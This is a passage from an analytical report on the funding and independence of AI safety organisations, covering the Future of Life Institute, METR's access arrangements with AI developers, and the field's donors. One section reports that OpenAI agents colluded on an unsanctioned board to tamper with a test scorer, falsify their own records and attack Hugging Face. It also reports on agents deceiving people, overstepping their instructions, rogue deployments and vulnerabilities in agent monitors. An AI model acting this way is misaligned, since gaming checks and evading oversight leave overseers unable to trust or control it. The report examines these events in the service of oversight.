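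Most of the rest left the institute's own accounts in 2022, when it made grants of $372.7 million and its net assets fell to $11.6 million. Two large grants went to sister charities that it had just set up. The Lightcone Foundation received $162.6 million, according to its tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings. The Future of Life Foundation received $25.0 million, according to Cause IQ, another database of charities. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a commercial database's list of the institute's grants, includes none large enough to account for the remaining amount of about $185 million.

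### An endowment that belongs to another charity

The institute says part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which Lightcone now appears to hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $45.2 million in grants from Lightcone and about $37,000 from all other donors combined.

Lightcone's fund is less permanent than the word "endowment" suggests. A university typically spends around 5% of its endowment a year so that the fund lasts indefinitely. Lightcone is paying out at several times that rate, and the institute's leaders are gradually spending the fund down. On its 2022 return, Lightcone answered "no" to the question of whether it held any endowment.

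At the end of 2022 Lightcone had $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and $11.6 million in privately held companies. An ordinary share-index fund would include Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the institute may well be living partly on the rising value of companies it wants governments to restrain. Lightcone could also have avoided those companies, and outsiders can't tell because the return doesn't list individual investments.

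### Spending, and how long the money will last

The institute's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The table combines the institute's published breakdown for 2025 with figures for earlier years from its *Audited Financial Statements*. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
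| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Contracts and professional fees | 2.8 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Media and outreach | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Personnel | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Events and travel | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Office and other | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **16.3** | **17.4** | **46.2** |

Grants were 58% of spending in 2025, so by this measure the Future of Life Institute is still mainly a funder, but it no longer funds only research. Its *2025 Grants* lists support for "Unmasking AI", a project meant to raise public awareness and influence regulation, and Kindora lists $120,000 for another group's advocacy on the EU's AI Act. The institute's own spending on media and outreach tripled in a year, and its 2026 advertising campaign, at $8 million, costs more than it spent on all media and outreach in 2025.

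The institute could not sustain its 2025 rate of spending on its own. Its latest Form 990, for 2024, shows net assets of $5.1 million, which would cover less than six weeks at that rate. How long it can continue depends on Lightcone, for which the figures are poor. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* has an unlabelled figure of $174.4 million that appears to be total assets from a later return. The return is probably for 2024, because the largest grant on the same page matches a gift of $21.05 million in the institute's accounts for that year.

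If Lightcone started 2025 with $174.4 million and keeps giving the institute about $45 million a year, the money will run out in late 2028. Investment gains would delay that, and Lightcone's grants to other groups would hasten it. Those grants have included several million dollars to a news project and to an affiliate, the Beneficial AI Foundation. The $174.4 million would last ten years at the institute's 2024 level of spending. If Lightcone started with only half as much and gave about $45 million a year, the money would be nearly gone by the end of 2026.

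### A rule about companies, and the people it leaves out

The institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also refuses money from all governments. The rule has cost it little since 2021, because it has a nine-figure fund and can afford to turn donors away.

Musk's early gift doesn't break the rule. He made it in 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI and eight years before he started xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The 2023 pause letter looks more awkward, because a suspicious reader could take it for a favour to an old donor. Musk signed it in March and launched xAI in July, and a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would have given a latecomer time to catch up.

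Little besides the timing supports that suspicion. A pause would have stopped xAI at the same point as everyone else. The institute no longer needed Musk's money, since Buterin had given it about fifty times as much as all its donors combined had given in its first seven years. In 2024 it also included xAI in the Index with the other companies.

But the published rule applies to companies and doesn't mention their founders, shareholders or employees. Musk could apparently still donate personally, although the institute would refuse a donation from the company he controls.

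Tallinn is a more serious test because he sits on the board today. Fortune (2020) traces his fear of AI to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. In 2021 he also led Anthropic's first big funding round. He has therefore invested in a company whose money the institute refuses, and he has donated to the institute itself. The institute replies that he is one of five directors and that the same conflict-of-interest policy covers them all. Its public statement on finances doesn't list his current holdings or explain whether he stands aside from decisions that affect companies he has invested in.

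So far the institute has not behaved as if it were protecting Anthropic's shareholders. The ban on superintelligence it supports would damage Anthropic as much as any of its rivals, and Anthropic received criticism in the Index along with the others. Smaller favours, such as choosing a more lenient panellist or never starting a campaign, would be much harder to detect. The institute could remove most of the doubt by publishing Tallinn's stakes and the votes he recuses himself from.

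Krakovna's case raises the same question, but about a job instead of an investment. Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and was an unpaid director of the institute in 2024, when it first graded the company. The donor rule doesn't apply here, because no money changed hands.

### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin said in a long post on X that his gift didn't mean he agreed with the institute's current politics. He said he had given the money on the basis of a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work for peace and better public knowledge. Since then, in his view, the institute had turned to cultural and political action.

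He mainly feared that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" would provoke a backlash, or solve the problem in a way that was authoritarian and fragile. He thought people could easily get round the safeguards that make an AI model refuse dangerous requests, so governments that relied on them might end up banning open-source systems or letting one approved company take over the field. He preferred to fund technology that helps society defend itself, and pointed to about $40 million he had recently committed to secure hardware and related work.

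The institute's reply is known mainly from Buterin's account. It told him that the world had changed since 2021, with AGI now much closer, and that it needed to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. In its statement on finances, the institute says that Buterin is its largest donor "by far" but has no formal or informal part in its decisions.

Buterin is right about the direction of the change, as the media budget shows, but he overstates it a little. The institute was campaigning for laws on autonomous weapons three years before his gift, and Kindora's list still includes research on nuclear war and several million dollars for the news project, which is close to the work on public knowledge that attracted him. His worry about concentrated power also applies to the institute's demands. A lasting ban on superintelligence would need an authority with the power to inspect computing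 centres and shut them down, and that authority could abuse its power. The institute can answer that a few companies are already gathering such power, and that better defensive tools may not arrive in time.

Buterin and the institute agree more on aims than on methods. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that he ended the same post by praising the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a "very good philosophical path forward".

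### Whom the institute answers to

The institute carried on and launched its largest campaign that same month. An organisation hoping for another cheque from Buterin would probably have softened its campaigns, or at least talked to him for longer. The institute does very well on the financial test of independence, at least for now. The gift was unconditional, so Buterin has no legal hold over the money. He could have kept some influence by paying in instalments or tying the gift to named projects, but he put speed first because he thought the coins were about to become worthless.

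The directors received what he gave up. In 2024 the board was still the five people who had founded the institute ten years earlier, two of whom, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, are from the same family. The accounts for 2025 show $470,826 in pay to one director and $333,185 in consulting fees to another. Nobody outside the board elects its members, and it has no nonprofit seats like those at the Partnership on AI.

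Lightcone could in theory check the institute by stopping its funding, but in 2022 the institute paid three of Lightcone's four directors: Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. Lightcone counted only one director as independent, which for tax purposes means roughly that the person takes no pay from the charity or its affiliates. That was presumably the fourth director, Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Aguirre, who runs the institute, was still on Lightcone's board in 2025.

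State officials and the IRS can act if the directors misuse charitable money, but it isn't their role to decide whether a ban on superintelligence is a good idea. Journalists can question the directors' judgement as well as the legality of what they do. In January 2023 the public learned from the Swedish magazine Expo that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that the institute had discovered the paper's views through its own checks a few months after the offer, and had withdrawn the grant at once. If so, the checks worked, but only months after the offer.

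European lobbying rules also make the institute's funding more transparent. Its audited accounts are on the German parliament's lobby register, with a note naming Lightcone as the source of the money, which its public US tax return would leave out.

Allies may have more influence over the institute than any of these. Its recent campaigns depend on support it can't buy, such as Hinton's signature and a teachers' union's endorsement. If scientists, churches and unions took their names off its statements, the institute would have to listen to them, which it never had to do with Buterin. That gives them some power over its public positions, but much less over pay, investments or the choice of directors.

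The directors' freedom is also temporary. If the estimate for Lightcone is roughly right, they will have to cut spending sharply by about 2028 or find new donors who can give tens of millions of dollars a year. Many people with enough money and interest in AI to do that made their fortunes in companies whose money the institute refuses to accept.

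## Evaluators that depend on developers for access

The Future of Life Institute can refuse developers' money and still criticise them, because a campaigner can do much of its work from public information. An evaluator, however, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it still needs their permission for such tests, and the developer usually has some say over what METR publishes afterwards.

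### What a developer can withhold

Evaluators need access to the model, and some kinds of access are much more useful than others. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it query both the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Testing without safeguards is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also let it read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which can reveal that a correct answer came from cheating.

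Evaluators can't learn everything they want to know from the model alone. METR wanted to rule out that OpenAI's models were just learning to avoid getting caught, but concluded that no ordinary pre-release test could settle this because the necessary information is in the company's internal systems. Outsiders also don't know which internal records exist, so a company can leave one out without refusing any request.

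Testing also uses a lot of computing. METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and price a model's use. In an investigation at OpenAI in August 2026, three researchers used about $400,000 worth of tokens in six days. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If OpenAI had kept the original limit, the researchers would have got through far less of the material, but it would have been hard to accuse the company of obstruction.

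A company can also leave evaluators little time by delaying access. METR received GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. An evaluator that signs a secrecy agreement to see internal records needs the company's permission to publish anything that relies on them.

A company can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it. It can reply slowly, provide a little less access than last time, or not invite the evaluator back for the next model.

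METR's record gives an idea of how much evaluators depend on developers' consent. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. METR could run those models without permission, but only after their release, and it could not see how the companies had trained them or used them internally.

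An evaluator is operationally independent if it can choose, run, publish and continue an assessment without anyone else's approval. METR comes close to this when it tests a model that anyone can download. With the leading American models, it has had to negotiate each of these steps, and the outcomes of those negotiations have varied a good deal between projects.

### From informal pilots to four companies' internal models

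METR ran its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude, in early 2023. It later described them as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to treat them as audits, as many had. METR had worked under secrecy agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release a model, and METR said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

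METR's access had improved by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that OpenAI's greater openness had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than before and that the company deserved credit. OpenAI still reviewed the text of METR's report. Replying to a question on LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers without access to the full text cannot check this.

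In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered whole companies instead of a single new model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to selected non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission.

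METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. However, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

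The terms were fairly good. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's posts on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR thought its broad access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Working with four companies at once probably also helped, since a company that stayed out would have been conspicuous. But the headline findings describe the companies together, so readers have less basis for criticising any one of them.

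A month later, METR returned to weaker terms for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it said it had changed no conclusions in response to their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

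### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, joined as a contractor to METR and is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He did most of the analysis of the transcripts, which recorded the agents' reasoning and actions.

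*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined in. Most often they were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some also developed ways to falsify their own records, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

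No outsider could have found this out without help from OpenAI, which supplied around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged conversations with its staff. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six matched a framework that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

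Those dates excluded agents' use of similar boards during training as early as May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training either, although METR considers this one of the central questions in any such case, as The Decoder reported. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.

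The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. Before the last visit it supplied roughly 1,200 further transcripts, and the investigators understood the role of the agent that had organised much of the cheating only after receiving them. In the earlier data, OpenAI could trace a quarter of the messages about the attack to the agent that wrote them. With the final data, METR could trace well over 95% of all activity on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. But if it had kept to the original two days, the public would probably have received a much poorer account, still called an "independent investigation", and would have had no easy way to tell that it was incomplete.

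The shortage of time also made the investigators rely on AI to read the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. MINT Research reports that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and that METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could redact the outside investigators' report. METR said in its opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text noted. OpenAI used the investigators' work to inform its own technical report, but Greenblatt and the others didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

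Two experts told Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that could bring in groups such as METR. Cotra likewise argued that such access shouldn't be left to a company's discretion. The investigators and their critics therefore seem to agree that the arrangement's main weakness is its dependence on the company's consent.

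### More access and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic announced what it called "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to know roughly as much about its systems as it does, since it can't publish everything. It can't do so because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

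Anthropic also says that evaluators need independence, and that operational dependence on the company threatens it. On a strict reading, METR's team does not meet this requirement, because it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. It is hard to see how else an evaluator could get such close access.

Five days later METR published a review it had begun under older and stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But they saw only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

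METR's November assessment went much deeper, using extensive internal data to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had secured the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

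The terms of METR's main projects in 2026 compare as follows.

| Project | What METR could use | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and selected non-public information from four companies | Each company chose which of its non-public evidence could appear, but had no editorial control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (June) | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions based on non-public information |
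| Hugging Face investigation (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, six days on the premises | OpenAI could redact, and METR reported whether the cuts mattered |
| Review of Anthropic on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November) | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the best evidence, which METR could disclose |

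A developer's formal power over a review doesn't reliably predict how much it will redact. Anthropic could have stopped the October review but left it untouched, then made heavy redactions in November, when it had less power. The most likely reason is that METR had seen more by then, including more that Anthropic didn't want competitors to read. If so, deeper access will tend to make evaluators' conclusions harder for readers to check. The loss is worse because, as METR noted, much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so another researcher might have read it differently.

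### Who designs the test and who controls the equipment

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

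An evaluator can have one without the other. The framework's name, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers the two kinds of authority, and access covers the terms on which an evaluator may use other people's resources. Adequacy means that those resources are enough for a sound test that suits the place where people will use the system. Independence is the ability to choose tests, run them, publish the results and continue testing.

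In this scheme, it matters greatly whether the provider can take the resource back. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but treat free credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's own.

They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then settled their differences by discussion.

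| Arrangement | Who designs | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal where the researchers could assess it |
| Dependent innovation | African researchers | Outsiders, or nobody because the project ran no models | 5 | Partial, or limited to critique and analysis |
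| Constrained independence | African researchers | African researchers, wholly or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

Uhura, a set of tests in African languages, is a typical case of dependent innovation. The African research community Masakhane designed it but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. The two projects with high independence were small. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips in one study. A South African team working on SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used its universities' hardware, rented computing and volunteer annotators.

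No project gained more than partial independence from control over the design alone. Adan and colleagues point out that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small and covers only projects with enough public documentation. None of the twelve projects documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to a pre-release version, so the results don't show that any group with a grant and some hardware can be fully independent. Sunbird and SAfriSenti avoided the problem METR faces by doing work that didn't require a developer's confidential information.

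To check whether poverty could explain the African results, the researchers also looked at the ten members of the international network of government AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. They coded each institute's role in three joint tests held in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so national income can't be the whole explanation, but the documents don't show whether either institute chose its role.

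Kenya's role grew. In its first documented exercise, it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the next, a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, it wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes still ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors but had little control over the scoring tool.

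METR isn't part of the study, but the distinction fits it well. It has its own money and normally designs its own tests, which puts it in a far stronger position than most of the African projects. But when it evaluates an unreleased model, the infrastructure it most needs is the model itself and the company's records, and the developer can withdraw both. At OpenAI in August, METR also gave up some of its design authority, because the company chose the dates and questions, which determined what METR could find out. More donations would let METR hire more people and pay for its own tokens, but wouldn't give it the right to see transcripts.

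Securing the means to continue an assessment may be the hardest part for evaluators. All twelve African projects had time-limited resources, and most of METR's agreements with developers cover a single project. Commenting on Anthropic's October announcement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A single assessment can reveal a problem, but checking whether the company has fixed it requires a later assessment on similar terms.

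### Whether evaluators soften their criticism

A developer can give an evaluator less access after a report it dislikes, so the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. The evaluator's staff know which companies have given them generous access, and that their most valuable research depends on that access continuing.

METR seems willing to criticise developers in its published work. In March, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and suspected that the company's tests had missed some misbehaviour because the model could tell when it was being evaluated. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested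 with the same setup. METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, the second time with a Redwood employee, and reports in its *Updates* that it found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

The criticism continued after Anthropic had opened its offices. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, although it was awkward for a company that presents itself as careful.

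This record is limited evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in both March and November, so its objections were more about the strength of the argument than the decision to go ahead. It would be a much harder test if METR thought a company should withdraw a profitable model. The published reports also can't show criticism that an evaluator chose not to write, or a question it dropped in negotiations because the company was sure to refuse.

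METR's confidentiality rules restrict its staff more visibly. As of February 2026, METR told staff to base any comment about a developer on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab is close to having a certain ability. New staff practise answering mock questions. Information about an unreleased model is shared only among the few people who work on it, and they refer to it by an animal codename. These precautions are sensible, and companies would be unlikely to share secrets without them. But they also make the people outside a company who know most about its models among the least free to discuss them.

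Developers also risk bad publicity if they cut off an evaluator. Anthropic has publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. If it ended METR's access after a harsh report, journalists would notice. METR also works with several developers, so no single one could end its research. This protects METR fairly well against losing access outright, but much less against a shorter visit or a narrower set of questions, which few outsiders would recognise as punishment.

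On balance the cooperation looks worthwhile. Without it the public would have only OpenAI's account of why hundreds of its agents attacked another company, and no outside view of how agents behave inside the four developers. So far dependence seems to have deprived readers of evidence more than of criticism, but that loss is still serious. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors in established fields can report a pass or a fail against a known standard, but researchers here are still arguing about what the evidence means. When a company redacts most of that evidence, only METR and the company can take part in the argument.

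## Who pays for the field

METR can turn down AI companies' money because other donors cover its costs. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors convened by the conference organisation TED. The money was METR's part of a $38 million project with the research institute RAND. Most AI safety groups rely on fewer donors, and one couple, whose fortune comes from Facebook, probably supplied more than half of the field's money in 2025. Many of the next donors will have made their money from Anthropic and OpenAI, so funding for checking AI companies may come to rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

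### How much money there is

The best available count comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that Manifund, a small funding platform, keeps for grant seekers. The November edition covers 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
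|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly a Facebook fortune | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Its own assets | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype and Facebook fortunes | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | Various | 32 | 138 |
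| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Manifund worked mostly from public grant databases, job advertisements and announcements, and it calls many of the numbers best guesses. Longview's $200 million, for instance, is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

On these figures, Coefficient provided 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide 54% in 2026. Both shares depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient's 2025 funding includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without it the share would be 67%. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. If only half of it went to AI, the field's total would be about $1.35 billion and Coefficient's share 37%.

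Coefficient's public database also leaves out some of its largest grants, which lowers the total. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The total excludes government funding, the companies' own safety research and foundations that mainly fund civil rights work.

### A few fortunes behind the safety grants

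Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes the couple supports. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to these causes in 2025, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for research on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of this came from other donors. If the same split applied to AI, the couple supplied about $327 million of the field's $566 million, or 58%.

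Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to the research organisation Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). This is slightly more than the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

Redwood Research, whose chief scientist joined METR's investigation at OpenAI, also depends on Coefficient. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still finances it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the current grant at $36 million, while Manifund lists more than $70 million over two years. The smaller sum may be one year's share of the larger. If so, Redwood receives about as much in a year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave across 88 grants in 2025.

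The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who sits on the Future of Life Institute's board. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the fund's 2025 funding at 86%. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder and contributed $29.0 million to the main round, while Tallinn contributed $34.1 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant scheme that is separate from the Lightcone Foundation behind the Future of Life Institute. A research group with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons could therefore list three funders while getting most of its money from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

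Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, is unusually open about this kind of dependence. Its *Funders* lists nine donors of $70,000 or more. Coefficient has given $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the total for donations listed with an amount. Its latest gift, in October 2026, was $22.7 million.

Many of these funders are also hard for newcomers to approach. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research, although Coefficient has some open calls. Critics whose work they overlook or consider unimportant have few other places to ask for a large sum. Grantees also cannot count on money before it arrives. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew an announced grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

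The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that AI's greater prominence had brought in few new donors. All the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Ethics and civil rights money

A different group of foundations pays for much of the work on workers' rights, discrimination and corporate accountability. Ten of them launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and plan to spend $500 million over five years, according to Partnership on AI (2026), one of the initiative's first grantees. The ten are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They intend to support artists, journalists and community organisations as well as technologists and academics.

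Many of these fortunes are much older than the AI industry. Ford's comes from cars, Mellon's from banking, Packard's from early electronics and computers, and Omidyar's from the auction site eBay. Mozilla is closer to today's AI developers, since it has long earned most of its income from a search deal with Google for its Firefox browser.

Humanity AI's budget averages $100 million a year, about a nineteenth of what Manifund's list shows for safety in 2026. The real gap is smaller because these foundations also make AI grants outside the joint fund, but nobody seems to have added those up. Some of them go to safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce the risks. The old division between the camps' funders still holds for most of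 the money, but none of the foundations follows it strictly.

### Developers' charities and governments

The OpenAI Foundation could soon be the second-largest safety funder. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's estimate for the year is $250 million. Groups working on AI safety can't apply, so for now the Foundation's staff choose whom to approach.

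Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company plans to put 5% of its own shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic and may give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people. Anthropic says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic will control the fund, while the founders can at least give as private individuals.

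Staff donations are another source of funding. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares, at three to one under a programme for early hires. About half of its staff take part in matching.

Other developers' charities also fund work on AI policy. Google.org paid for *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, the report that called for independent funding for civil society. Its authors declared no conflicts of interest.

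Governments could fund the field instead of industry, but their grants to outside groups are comparatively small. According to Manifund, a US scheme called AI Forge, run by the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Researchers who take its grants may therefore receive developers' money through a government. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also promised computing power for British safety and security research, which it valued at $250 million over five years.

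### A projection of $40 billion a year

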